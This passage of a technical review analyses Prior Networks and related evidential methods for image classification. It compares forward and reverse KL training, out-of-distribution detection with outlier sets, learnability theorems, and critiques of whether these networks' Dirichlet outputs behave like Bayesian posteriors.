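Training with forward KL also made Prior Networks worse at labelling ordinary images. Malinin and Gales trained both kinds of Prior Network without the extra cross-entropy term used in 2018. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method mislabelled. Each figure is an average over five runs, except the one for the ensemble of five networks.

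| Dataset | Classes | Standard network | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVHN | 10 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8.0 | 14.7 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 30.4 | – | 28.1 | 26.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 41.7 | – | 40.3 | 36.9 |

The paper gives no forward-KL results for the two datasets with many classes, one of which is TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. It says that training on this criterion is difficult for those datasets, but doesn't describe what happened.

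The derivation doesn't fully explain the extra errors. At the minimum of the forward loss, the class with the most labels still has the largest parameter, so the predicted label would be right even though its probability is too low. The errors must therefore come from how training proceeds or from limits on what the network can fit. The learning rates also differed between the two losses by a factor of 100 on SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets, so the direction of the divergence was not the only difference in the comparison.

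Reverse KL needs no extra cross-entropy term because, as Malinin and Gales show, it is approximately equal to β times the ordinary cross-entropy plus a term that drives the precision towards β + K. With β = 100, the cross-entropy part dominates the loss.

A replication found a smaller benefit from reverse KL. In *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020) trained Prior Networks on CIFAR-10 and got errors of 11.7 per cent with forward KL and 9.4 per cent with reverse KL, compared with 5.9 per cent for their standard network. They trained the standard network with stochastic gradient descent but could not train the Prior Networks that way, so they used Adam instead. Reverse KL therefore matched ordinary training only in the 2019 comparison, where the standard network was weaker.

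The replication also tested detection on CIFAR-10 without added noise, with TinyImageNet as the outliers. The forward-KL network had an AUROC of 73.3 using mutual information and 93.7 using differential entropy, while the reverse-KL network had an AUROC of about 98 with either measure. That fits the theory, but Malinin and Gales had reported 92.4 for forward KL using mutual information on the same datasets. It is therefore uncertain how much forward KL worsens detection by mutual information on images without added noise.

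### Flat targets and many classes

Nandy and colleagues accept the case for reverse KL but argue that it leaves a related problem. For an ambiguous input, the loss divides the β units of concentration among the overlapping classes. The resulting Dirichlet is more spread out than the one for a clear input, and so closer to the flat Dirichlet that the network learns for outliers. They compare a Dirichlet with concentration parameters (0.01, 0.01, 101.98) to one with (34, 34, 34). Both have a precision of 102, but the mutual information is about 0.0008 for the first and 0.0097 for the second.

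The example exaggerates the effect because it uses parameters of 0.01 for the wrong classes. Reverse KL is lowest for a clear input at (101, 1, 1), which has a mutual information of 0.008. Clear and ambiguous inputs therefore have almost the same mutual information at the minimum, and with three classes both are far below the outlier's 0.265.

However, the gap narrows as the number of classes grows. The target precision is β + K for familiar inputs and K for outliers, so with β fixed at 100, the ratio between them falls from 34 with three classes to 2 with a hundred. The table shows the effect on mutual information when all labels are equally likely.

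| Classes | Each parameter, ambiguous input | Mutual information, ambiguous input | Mutual information, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3 | 0.010 | 0.265 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.040 | 0.374 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.418 |

With a hundred classes, even a perfectly clear input has a mutual information of 0.21, because its 99 wrong classes each have a parameter of 1. Data uncertainty adds little to that. The larger problem is that, with many classes, the flat target isn't very different from any familiar target. Raising β would increase the difference, but Nandy and colleagues report that larger values make the network hard to optimise.

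Trained networks also deviate from the minimum in the way Nandy and colleagues describe. If reverse KL were fitted exactly, precision would be the same for every familiar input and could not be used to detect errors. In their tests, low precision identified misclassified images with an AUROC of 88.7 on CIFAR-10, 73.1 on CIFAR-100 and 70.2 on TinyImageNet. Networks therefore give flatter Dirichlets to familiar images they misclassify, which makes those images easier to mistake for outliers.

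### Concentration parameters below one

Nandy and colleagues propose replacing the flat Dirichlet for outliers with one whose parameters are well below 1, as in the earlier example of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). With three classes, that example has far higher mutual information than any Dirichlet with parameters over 1.

Changing the outlier target in the reverse-KL loss from 1 to 0.1 lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 83.8 to 80.4, with TinyImageNet as the test outliers. That loss is still minimized when the parameter for each class is 0.1, but the trained network often gave outliers a mixture of parameters above and below 1.

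Nandy and colleagues therefore dropped the KL divergence and controlled the mean and the precision with separate terms:

L_in = E_in[ −ln p(y | x) − (λ_in/K) Σ_c sigmoid(z_c) ]

L_out = E_out[ −(1/K) Σ_c ln p(c | x) − (λ_out/K) Σ_c sigmoid(z_c) ]

L = L_in + γ L_out

The first term in each line is a cross-entropy, which pulls the mean towards the correct label for in-domain data and towards equal probabilities for outliers. The second term acts on the precision. Since α_c = exp(z_c), sigmoid(z_c) equals α_c/(1 + α_c), which rises with the concentration parameter but never exceeds 1. Rewarding the precision itself, which has no such bound, would let the logits grow until the cross-entropy became negligible, and in practice doing so made the training loss numerically undefined.

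A positive λ raises all the logits and a negative λ lowers them. The main version uses λ_in = 0.5 and λ_out = 1/K − 0.5, which is −0.4 for ten classes. Nandy and colleagues intended logits of about 5 for familiar inputs and −5 for outliers, which correspond to concentration parameters of about 148 and 0.007. They also trained a version in which both values of λ are positive, so that outliers get a flatter Dirichlet than familiar inputs but not one concentrated in the corners. When both values are zero, the loss becomes that of outlier exposure, which trains an ordinary classifier to give all classes equal probability on outliers.

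The next table gives AUROC for four losses. For the three Prior Networks, the score is mutual information. Outlier exposure doesn't produce a Dirichlet distribution, so its score is the probability of the most likely class.

| In-domain data | Test outliers | Outlier exposure | Reverse KL | New loss, λ_out positive | New loss, λ_out negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 98.2 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
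| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 89.5 | 83.8 | 92.2 | 94.5 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 89.5 | 82.5 | 99.5 | 99.6 |

The new loss beats reverse KL by a wide margin on the datasets with many classes, where the flat target is weakest. Most of the gain doesn't depend on pushing outliers below 1, since the version with a positive λ_out achieves nearly all of it on TinyImageNet and most of it on CIFAR-100. In a cleaner comparison on CIFAR-100, with λ_in kept at 0.5, setting λ_out to zero gave 93.6, against 94.5 for the negative value. Reverse KL also did worse than outlier exposure in all three rows, so its Dirichlet brought no advantage over a single set of probabilities on these tests.

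AUROC pools ambiguous inputs with clear ones, so it can't test the claim about ambiguous inputs. Nandy and colleagues therefore measured how far apart the uncertainty scores of misclassified images and outliers were, using the KL divergence between normal distributions fitted to the two groups. On CIFAR-100 the divergence rose from 1.8 with reverse KL to 44.5 with the negative λ_out, but on CIFAR-10 it rose only from 1.4 to 2.1. One of the two scores used is the logarithm of the negated differential entropy, which becomes large when parameters fall below 1, so part of the increase on CIFAR-100 comes from the choice of score.

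Malinin and Gales treat Dirichlet parameters below 1 as a defect, but their argument concerns familiar inputs, for which the label probabilities are knowable and the Dirichlet should be sharp around those probabilities. Nandy and colleagues deliberately use parameters below 1 for outliers. Ulmer and colleagues list such parameters as an alternative to the flat Dirichlet for signalling distributional uncertainty.

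The two positions are compatible as long as the parameters for familiar inputs stay above 1. When Nandy and colleagues set λ_in to zero, which removed the upward pressure on those parameters, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 dropped from 94.5 to 91.1. They attribute the drop to familiar inputs also ending up with parameters below 1.

The corner-seeking Dirichlet is harder to defend as a statement of ignorance. It implies that one of the known classes is almost certainly right and only its identity is in doubt, which makes little sense for an image of a shoe given to a digit classifier. It also can't be interpreted as label counts added to a flat prior, because the counts would have to be negative. It is useful as a marker because it is easy to separate from the output for familiar inputs.

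The marker works only with the matching uncertainty measure. On CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet, the network with a negative λ_out scored 99.0 using mutual information and 6.0 using differential entropy. The reverse happened on noisy MNIST, where the ambiguous digits were the inputs pushed towards the corners and mutual information failed.

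## What the mathematics says about the need for outliers

The calculation for familiar inputs left out the outlier half of the loss. Adding it gives a formula for the precision at every input that the in-domain data or the outlier training set covers. At the minimum of the reverse-KL loss, the precision depends on how common the input is in the in-domain data compared with the outlier set.

### The precision as a density ratio

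Write p_in(x) for the density of the in-domain data at input x, p_out(x) for the density of the outlier training set, and p(c|x) for the label probabilities. With reverse KL, the contribution of x to the 2019 loss is

p_in(x) Σ_c p(c|x) KL( Dir(α) ‖ Dir(β^(c)) ) + γ p_out(x) KL( Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) )

This is a weighted sum of reverse divergences from K + 1 targets: a sharp one for each class and a flat one. As with familiar inputs, the best Dirichlet has the weighted average of the targets' parameters. The sharp targets together have the share

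w(x) = p_in(x) / ( p_in(x) + γ p_out(x) )

of the total weight, and the flat target has the rest. Every target gives every class a parameter of at least 1. The target for label c gives class c an extra β, and its share of the weight is w(x) p(c|x). The minimum is therefore at

α_c(x) = 1 + β w(x) p(c|x), with precision α0(x) = K + β w(x)

Malinin and Gales noted in 2019 that reverse KL interpolates the parameters at the boundary between the two datasets, by an amount that depends on γ. The formula gives the exact amount, assuming unlimited data and a network that can fit any function.

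If x were drawn from a mixture of the two datasets, with γ outliers for every in-domain example, the weight w(x) would be the probability that x came from the in-domain data. The precision is βw(x) + K. The table shows the result for an input whose label is clear, with three classes, β = 100 and γ = 1.

| Outlier density relative to in-domain density | w(x) | Concentration parameters | Precision | Mutual information |
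|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101, 1, 1 | 103 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 51, 1, 1 | 53 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 10.1, 1, 1 | 12.1 | 0.070 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 1.99, 1, 1 | 3.99 | 0.207 |
| No in-domain data | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.265 |

Where outliers and in-domain data are equally dense, the precision falls by about half, but the Dirichlet is still sharp. The mutual information comes close to its value for the flat Dirichlet only where outliers are roughly a hundred times denser than in-domain data.

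Raising γ from 1 to 10, the value Malinin and Gales used for reverse KL on SVHN, has the same effect as making the outliers ten times denser everywhere. It lowers the precision wherever the datasets overlap but doesn't change the ranking of inputs by precision, which depends only on p_in(x)/p_out(x). So neither γ nor β affects the AUROC of a precision-based detector at the exact minimum, and any effect they have in practice must come from imperfect training.

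The formula also shows how much harm a contaminated outlier set does. Suppose a tenth of the outliers are in-domain examples, drawn from the same distribution as the in-domain training data. For a familiar input with γ = 1, w(x) is 1/1.1, and the precision drops only from 103 to 94. With γ = 10, it drops to 53.

### What other outlier-trained methods estimate

Other methods that learn from outliers turn out to estimate the same quantities. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared several of them with a plain binary classifier that separates in-domain data from outliers. One adds an extra class for outliers, and another lowers an "energy" score computed from the logits for in-domain data and raises it for outliers. Both can recover the binary classifier's answer, which is w(x). For outlier exposure, the ideal output is

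p(c) = w(x) p(c|x) + (1 − w(x))/K

These results describe the best possible output with unlimited data. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that a real network may approach this output arbitrarily slowly, and that its design may bias it towards other solutions before it gets there. They also assume that both distributions have densities, and recommend an outlier distribution that covers every possible input, since w(x) is undefined where both densities are zero.

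Outlier exposure combines w(x) and p(c|x) in a single set of probabilities. With three classes and w(x) = 1/11, it gives the leading class of a clear input a probability of 0.39, which could equally mean that the classes overlap. At the same w(x), a Prior Network gives the leading class 0.83 and has a precision of 12. Both quantities can be read off its parameters:

w(x) = (α0 − K)/β and p(c|x) = (α_c − 1)/(α0 − K)

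A Prior Network trained to the exact minimum therefore contains the same information as an ordinary classifier plus a binary one. Its advantage over outlier exposure is keeping the two answers separate. For detection alone, there is no mathematical reason to expect a Prior Network to beat a binary classifier trained on the same outliers.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the choice of loss mattered little. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95 per cent of in-domain images and measured the share of outliers it also accepted. Averaged over five combinations of datasets, the share was 61 per cent for an ordinary classifier and between 18 and 20 per cent for the methods they trained on outliers. They didn't include Prior Networks in that comparison.

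### Training without outliers

Setting γ to zero removes the outlier term, so w(x) = 1 wherever there are in-domain data, and the target precision is β + K at every training input. A network can reach the minimum of this loss by giving this same precision to every image, whether of a digit or a shoe. Its output would then contain no more information than a softmax output. Malinin and Gales trained their 2019 networks for MNIST and TinyImageNet without outliers, but used them only to compare classification errors.

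A network trained this way may still output flatter Dirichlets for some unfamiliar inputs. The sharp target (101, 1, 1) corresponds to logits of about 4.6, 0 and 0, and the flat target to logits of zero. Pearce and colleagues observed weaker activations on unfamiliar images. If these bring the largest logit closer to zero, the precision falls too. That would be a side effect of how the network processes images, because the loss does not reward it.

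### Inputs that neither dataset covers

Adding outliers determines the precision only where there are outliers. At an input where both densities are zero, any output gives the same loss, and w(x) is 0/0. What the network does there depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the course of training.

For ReLU networks, the theorem of Hein and colleagues describes what happens far from the origin. Along a straight line outward, each logit eventually becomes v_c t + a_c, where t is the distance and v_c and a_c are constants. The concentration parameters are the exponentials of the logits, so the precision becomes

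α0 = Σ_c exp(v_c t + a_c)

If any slope v_c is positive, the precision grows exponentially. If all are negative, it shrinks towards zero, far below the flat Dirichlet's value of K. The table gives an example of each case, starting from a point where the network correctly outputs (1, 1, 1).

| Distance t | Precision, logits t/2, 0, 0 | Mutual information | Precision, logits −t/2, −t, −t | Mutual information |
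|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.265 | 3 | 0.265 |
| 10 | 150 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.080 |
| 20 | 22,028 | < 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |

Mutual information falls in both cases because it can't exceed the entropy of the mean prediction, and by the theorem one class eventually takes nearly all the probability in almost every direction. Differential entropy also falls, and without limit. By both measures, a sufficiently distant input would therefore appear more familiar than the training data. This holds for any weights that meet the theorem's mild condition, so training on outliers can push the problem farther out but can't remove it.

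Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) observed this kind of growth in *Posterior Network*. They trained a reverse-KL Prior Network on MNIST with uniform noise as the outliers, and gave it a two-unit layer just before the output so they could map its uncertainty over all values of those units. The network became more confident farther from the data. The calculation above applies directly because the output layer computes linear functions of the two units and then exponentiates them.

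The theorem shows that a standard architecture won't output the flat Dirichlet by default. Because pixel values are bounded, it doesn't prove that a Prior Network will be overconfident on any particular photograph.

Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function (RBF) networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink towards zero with distance from the training examples. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so the class probabilities are nearly equal. If we exponentiate those logits, every concentration parameter approaches 1, which gives the flat Dirichlet that Malinin and Gales wanted without training on outliers. But this guarantee depends on distance between raw inputs, which is a poor guide to what an image shows. In 2018, Hein and colleagues called a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem. Gillis and Trappenberg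 list several later attempts, including a Bayesian last layer and a network that measures RBF distance from the centre of each class, both from 2020.

### From a ring of points to a shell of images

In the 2019 example with three clusters, the thin shell of outliers was a ring in the plane, so every path from the data to the outside had to cross it. A modest number of points can cover a ring without large gaps. A small network that outputs a flat Dirichlet everywhere on the ring will probably continue to do so for some distance beyond it, even though the loss does not constrain the output there.

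The same construction fails for images because they have too many dimensions. In the plane, two axes through the middle of the data make four quadrants, so four outliers are enough to put one in each. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the corresponding axes divide the space into 2^3072 regions, a number with 925 digits. Any practical dataset would leave nearly all of these regions without an outlier.

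It is also unclear where the shell should go. Malinin and Gales could calculate where their data thin out because they generated the three clusters from known normal distributions, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs of cats and lorries.

Hein and colleagues used noise images as outliers and trained networks to assign them equal class probabilities, but the networks were still highly confident on very similar images. Adding more noise images seemed inefficient, so they changed each pixel of a noise image by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to search for the nearby image that the network classified most confidently, and trained on that image instead. This closes gaps around the available outliers, but not in regions far from all of them.

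### Can any outlier set be enough?

Charpentier and colleagues regard the whole approach as "hopeless" because out-of-distribution data includes everything that doesn't come from the data distribution, which is too much for any explicit dataset to characterise. They add that a Prior Network has no overall limit on its precision. If precision is interpreted as a count of observations, the total across the input space can be far larger than the training set. Their alternative, the Posterior Network, enforces a limit on this total and needs no outliers.

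Uniform noise covers every possible image, and using it as the outlier distribution makes p_out(x) constant, so the ideal precision rises and falls with the in-domain density alone. Bitterwolf and colleagues likewise prove that, for detectors, ranking inputs by their true density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates the data from uniform noise. But this equivalence requires the true density or unlimited samples, and a finite sample of noise will essentially never include anything that looks like a photograph. They also argue that learning to tell certain classes of photograph from noise provides little useful information about photographs of other classes.

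A Prior Network may not need to see every outlier, because it may learn features that distinguish the in-domain data from many kinds of outlier at once. A classifier likewise doesn't need to see every cat, but the cats in an ordinary test set come from the same distribution as the cats in training, and statistical learning theory uses that fact to predict test performance. No such link connects the outliers in training with those that turn up later, so whether the network generalises from one to the other is an empirical question.

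The tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues partly support the reply. They used CIFAR-10 as in-domain data and OpenImages, a large and varied collection of photographs, as outliers. The table gives the percentage of outliers that each detector accepted when it accepted 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, so lower is better. The binary classifier shares its hidden layers with an ordinary classifier, and its output estimates w(x).

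| Test outliers | Ordinary classifier | Binary classifier | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages, test set | 63.7 | 0.04 | 3.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 47.9 | 4.7 | 9.6 |
| CelebA (faces) | 76.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Uniform noise | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.4 | 53.9 | 42.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4 | 77.5 | 54.1 |

The binary classifier rejected nearly all the house numbers, faces and noise without training on any of them, but on CIFAR-100 it did worse than a classifier trained without outliers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of Tiny Images, so the binary classifier may have learned to recognise the style of that collection rather than the ten classes. Outlier exposure did better on CIFAR-100, probably because its score also depends on the network's confidence in the class.

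For a Prior Network, this suggests that precision alone is risky when the test outliers may resemble the in-domain data more than the training outliers do. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the product of w(x) and the highest class probability as the safest score when the test outliers are unknown. A Prior Network's parameters are enough to compute this product.

### When detection is learnable

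Theoretical work has also examined whether a detector can succeed without any outliers in training. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) considers an algorithm that receives only labelled in-domain examples and must then label new in-domain inputs and flag outliers. It must do this for every pair of in-domain and outlier distributions in a specified set. The paper calls detection learnable if the algorithm's expected loss approaches the best achievable with the available classifiers as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair.

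If the set contains every possible pair of in-domain and outlier distributions, detection is not learnable unless the available classifiers all divide inputs into familiar and unfamiliar in the same way. This is because the two distributions can overlap. When an input can come from either one, the best decision depends on how common outliers are among such inputs, and in-domain examples provide no information about that.

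Ruling out overlap isn't enough either. Detection remains unlearnable if three conditions hold:

- for every input, some available classifier flags it as an outlier;
- the classifiers' ways of separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs have a finite VC dimension, which means that there is a largest number of inputs they can label in every possible way;
- there is no finite limit on the number of inputs that a classifier may accept as in-domain.

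Fang and colleagues study fully connected ReLU networks and detectors that threshold a softmax or energy score from such networks. They show that when in-domain and out-of-distribution inputs do not overlap, some architecture makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The result assumes that the loss for confusing two in-domain classes is no greater than the loss for flagging an in-domain input as an outlier.

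Digital images meet the finiteness condition because each pixel has a limited number of values, but this is little help. With finitely many inputs and no overlap, a detector could accept the inputs it has seen and reject the rest. This works once the training set is large compared with the number of possible inputs, which is 256^3072 for CIFAR-sized images.

Fang and colleagues obtained more useful results by narrowing the set of distributions. If the inputs are bounded and there are only finitely many possible in-domain distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. For each in-domain distribution and any tolerance, however small, a single classifier must come within that tolerance of the lowest possible error on the in-domain data and on every outlier distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable when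 the in-domain and outlier distributions together fill a known region of finite size with density bounded above and below, some available classifier makes no errors, and the classifiers are limited in complexity. Any part of the region without in-domain data must then contain outliers, so the assumption that the distributions fill the region provides some of the information that an outlier set would.

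A follow-up paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), adapted the theory to the usual evaluation metrics and again found several settings in which detection is not learnable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxed the requirement for learnability by letting the necessary sample size depend on the particular distributions, a condition called non-uniform learnability. It considered only the separation of in-domain inputs from outliers.

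| Assumption about the distributions | Learnable if the sample size may vary | Learnable with one sample size for all |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap larger than a known distance τ | Yes | Yes, if the in-domain region has a bounded diameter |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, if the in-domain region has a bounded diameter |
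| No overlap, and a convex in-domain region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| No overlap, a convex in-domain region and an in-domain density | Yes | No, even with a bounded diameter |

The first row strengthens the earlier impossibility result and disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The positive results use a cautious rule that accepts an input only if it could not be an outlier under any pair of distributions consistent with the training examples. When the gap τ is known, the rule accepts everything within τ of a training example. It needs enough examples to cover the in-domain region with balls of radius τ, and that number can grow exponentially with the dimension, as it did for the shell.

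These theorems concern the worst case over a set of distributions, so they don't imply that detection must fail on any particular outlier or benchmark. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. The theorems also don't apply directly to a Prior Network trained with an outlier set. If later outliers come from the same distribution as that set, detection is ordinary binary classification, and the usual theory covers it. If they come from a different distribution, detection requires a further assumption, such as a gap between the data and the outliers in the network's learned features, and the Prior Network loss does nothing to make that assumption true.

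## What the mathematics says about mimicking a posterior

A posterior narrows as evidence accumulates, and a Prior Network's Dirichlet should do the same if it is to mimic one. But the precision that minimizes the reverse-KL loss is K + βw(x), where w(x) compares the densities of in-domain data and outliers. This formula does not include the number of training examples, which gives reason to doubt that the Dirichlet narrows as a posterior would.

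### Ten labels and ten thousand

Suppose one kind of input occurs repeatedly, and 70 per cent of its labels are class one, 20 per cent class two and 10 per cent class three. If the prior is the flat Dirichlet (1, 1, 1), Bayes' rule adds 1 to the matching parameter for each label, so the precision after N labels is 3 + N. At the minimum of the reverse-KL loss with β = 100 and no outliers nearby, each parameter is 1 plus 100 times the frequency of its label, so the precision is 103 for any N.

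| Labels | Posterior | Standard deviation, class one | Mutual information | Prior Network | Standard deviation, class one | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8, 3, 2 | 0.130 | 0.071 | 71, 21, 11 | 0.045 | 0.0096 |
| 100 | 71, 21, 11 | 0.045 | 0.0096 | 71, 21, 11 | 0.045 | 0.0096 |
| 10,000 | 7001, 2001, 1001 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 71, 21, 11 | 0.045 | 0.0096 |

The network's Dirichlet matches the posterior at 100 labels because β happens to equal N there. With 10 labels it is about three times too narrow, and with 10,000 it is about ten times too wide.

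This happens because the loss is an average over examples. If the training set became a thousand times larger with the same label frequencies, the average loss would be the same for every setting of the weights, so its minimum would not change. A posterior, however, would become sharper, because the new labels are additional evidence.

*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) proves this in a general form. The paper uses "evidential deep learning" for methods, including Prior Networks, in which one network outputs a distribution over predictions. For any prior and any model of the labels, minimising the reverse-KL loss amounts to fitting one fixed target per input. For a Dirichlet, that target is the averaged one from the earlier calculation, with parameters 1 + βp(c|x).

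The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network that can fit any function, so it doesn't cover small training sets. Shen and colleagues therefore trained models with several of these methods on samples of increasing size. Test accuracy rose, but the average mutual information on held-out data hardly changed.

### One loss under several names

The same objection applies to methods that look more Bayesian than Prior Networks. The logarithm of the target density for label y is β ln μ_y plus a constant, so the in-domain loss for one example is

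KL( Dir(α) ‖ Dir(β^(y)) ) = β E[ −ln μ_y ] + KL( Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) ) + constant

Dividing by β and writing λ = 1/β gives

E[ −ln μ_y ] + λ KL( Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) )

This is the loss of Belief Matching, a method derived from variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior. The Posterior Network of Charpentier and colleagues subtracts λ times the differential entropy instead of adding the KL term. Because the flat density is constant, the two losses differ only by a constant. Shen and colleagues conclude that the different motivations for these losses matter little. The methods still differ in whether they train on outliers and in how they compute the concentration parameters.

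Summed over N labels for the same kind of input, the loss in this form includes N penalties for moving away from the flat prior, each with weight λ. Bayesian inference includes the prior only once, so the two agree only if λ = 1/N, or equivalently β = N.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) pointed out in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* that the prior's influence never fades, because there is one prior per training example. They considered lowering λ as the dataset grows, but objected that someone outside the learning process would then control the uncertainty. Images also pose a practical difficulty, because N would have to be the number of labels that bear on a particular image, which varies between images and is unknown.

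The choice of β also affects the estimate of data uncertainty. For labels split 70/20/10, the true entropy is 0.80 nats, while the average entropy under the best Dirichlet is 0.85 with β = 10 and 0.81 with β = 100. This distortion is small, but it becomes large when there are many classes. With a hundred classes and β = 100, an input that always has the same label has a true entropy of zero, but the average entropy under the best Dirichlet is 2.76.

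### Precision as energy

Shen and colleagues argue that these networks are better understood as energy-based detectors of unfamiliar inputs. The energy is minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. In a Prior Network, that sum is the precision. Training lowers the energy towards −ln(β + K) for in-domain inputs and raises it towards −ln K for outliers. With K = 3 classes and β = 100, these targets are −4.6 and −1.1.

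Two of their experiments support this reading. In the first, they lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.0001, which corresponds to raising β from 10 to 10,000. On CIFAR-10, lower values of λ improved average detection across four sets of test outliers. A β of 10,000 makes little sense as a count of labels for each kind of image, since the training set has only 50,000 images, but it is a reasonable way to separate two groups of scores. β doesn't affect the ranking of inputs at the exact minimum, so the gain must come from how the networks train.

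The second experiment replaced the reverse KL divergence with the squared difference between the logarithms of the network's parameters and those of the target. This loss doesn't require a Dirichlet. It has the same minimum as the reverse KL divergence for a clear input, but for three equally likely labels its minimum is at 4.7 per class instead of 34.3. The scores were still comparable, both for detecting unfamiliar images and for detecting ambiguous ones.

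The detection results therefore don't depend on the Bayesian derivation of the loss. But the energy interpretation applies only to the Dirichlet's precision. Its mean still estimates the class probabilities, as in any classifier.

### Losses that collapse to a point

Critics of these methods have analysed two kinds of loss that fail in different ways. Bengs and colleagues began with losses that do not penalise the network's output for differing from the prior. That output is a distribution Q over class probabilities, and the loss is the cross-entropy averaged over probabilities drawn from Q.

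Suppose a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses. The average loss per toss is 0.664 for the two-class Dirichlet (7, 3), 0.616 for (70, 30), and 0.611 for a point mass at 0.7. Cross-entropy is convex, so spreading Q's predictions around their mean can only raise the average loss. These losses would be the same for 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. The best Q is therefore a single point after any number of tosses, which represents complete certainty about the coin's bias.

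Bengs and colleagues require two things of a loss. The expected uncertainty should fall as the sample grows, and Q should converge to a point mass at the true probabilities. A loss that yields a point mass from the start fails the first requirement.

With the penalty included, λ is positive and the collapse no longer occurs. Bengs and colleagues gave two more theorems for this case, one for values of λ that are too large and one for values that are too small. Shen and colleagues found that both proofs wrongly treat the differential entropy of a point mass as zero, when it is minus infinity. A point mass therefore incurs an infinite penalty under any positive λ, so even a small λ prevents the collapse, and the theorem about small values fails. The conclusion about large values holds more widely than Bengs and colleagues claimed, because for every positive λ the best Dirichlet keeps a fixed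 width regardless of the amount of data.

The Prior Network loss belongs to the second case, so the criticism that such methods always end in false certainty doesn't apply to it. Its flaw is that the width of the output distribution is set in advance and may be too narrow or too wide. With λ = 1, the best output for a fair coin is the Dirichlet (1.5, 1.5), which is close to flat even after unlimited tosses. With the usual β of 100, the best output is the much narrower (51, 51).

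A simulation by Bengs and colleagues seems to contradict this, but it appears to show the narrowing that a single prior produces and does not test the Prior Network loss. They computed the best Q for coin tosses with a squared-error loss and measured its entropy in bits after dividing the range of probabilities into 1,000 bins. For a fair coin and λ = 1, the entropy fell from 9.6 with 10 tosses to 3.2 with 100,000. With a separate penalty for each toss, it should have stayed at about 9.96, just below the maximum. The published values fit a loss that includes the penalty only once for the entire sample. For 100,000 tosses, that loss gives 3.21 bits with λ = 1 and 4.87 with λ = 10, and the published value for λ = 10 is also 4.87.

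### What one label can reveal

A different loss might avoid both faults. For ordinary class probabilities, cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster minimises the expected loss only by reporting the true probabilities. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) examines whether any loss gives the same guarantee when the forecaster reports a distribution over probabilities.

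A short argument shows that none can if it compares the report with one label at a time. Let Q be the forecaster's actual belief, with mean class probabilities μ̄_c, and let R be the report. The forecaster's expected loss is

Σ_c μ̄_c L(R, c)

which depends on Q only through its mean. Suppose one forecaster is sure that a coin is fair, while another is sure that it has either two heads or two tails and thinks the two equally likely. Both expect heads with probability 0.5, so any report has the same expected loss for both. No loss can make each forecaster's honest report the unique best one.

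Bengs and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that a loss meeting either of two conditions can't be proper, even in the weaker sense that allows other reports to tie with the honest one. They note that the two conditions don't cover every loss. The first condition is that the loss is continuous, apart from minor exceptions, and falls exactly when the mean prediction gives more probability to the observed label.

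This argument is too strong as stated. With two classes, the squared error of the mean prediction meets the condition, and an honest report minimises its expected value, as does every other report with the same mean. But this loss doesn't help measure knowledge uncertainty, because it ignores the spread.

Shen and colleagues object that the analysis covers only losses computed from labels, whereas many methods minimise a KL divergence from a target distribution. The objection is sound when the target comes from a source other than the labels, such as an ensemble's predictions. But it doesn't exempt the Prior Network loss from the analysis, because the label and β determine the in-domain target and the designers choose the flat target for outliers.

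Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning at this level has to be Bayesian and requires a prior. Replacing the prior with data would require repeated draws of the class probabilities for an input, which don't exist because the true probabilities are fixed.

### Comparison with retrained classifiers

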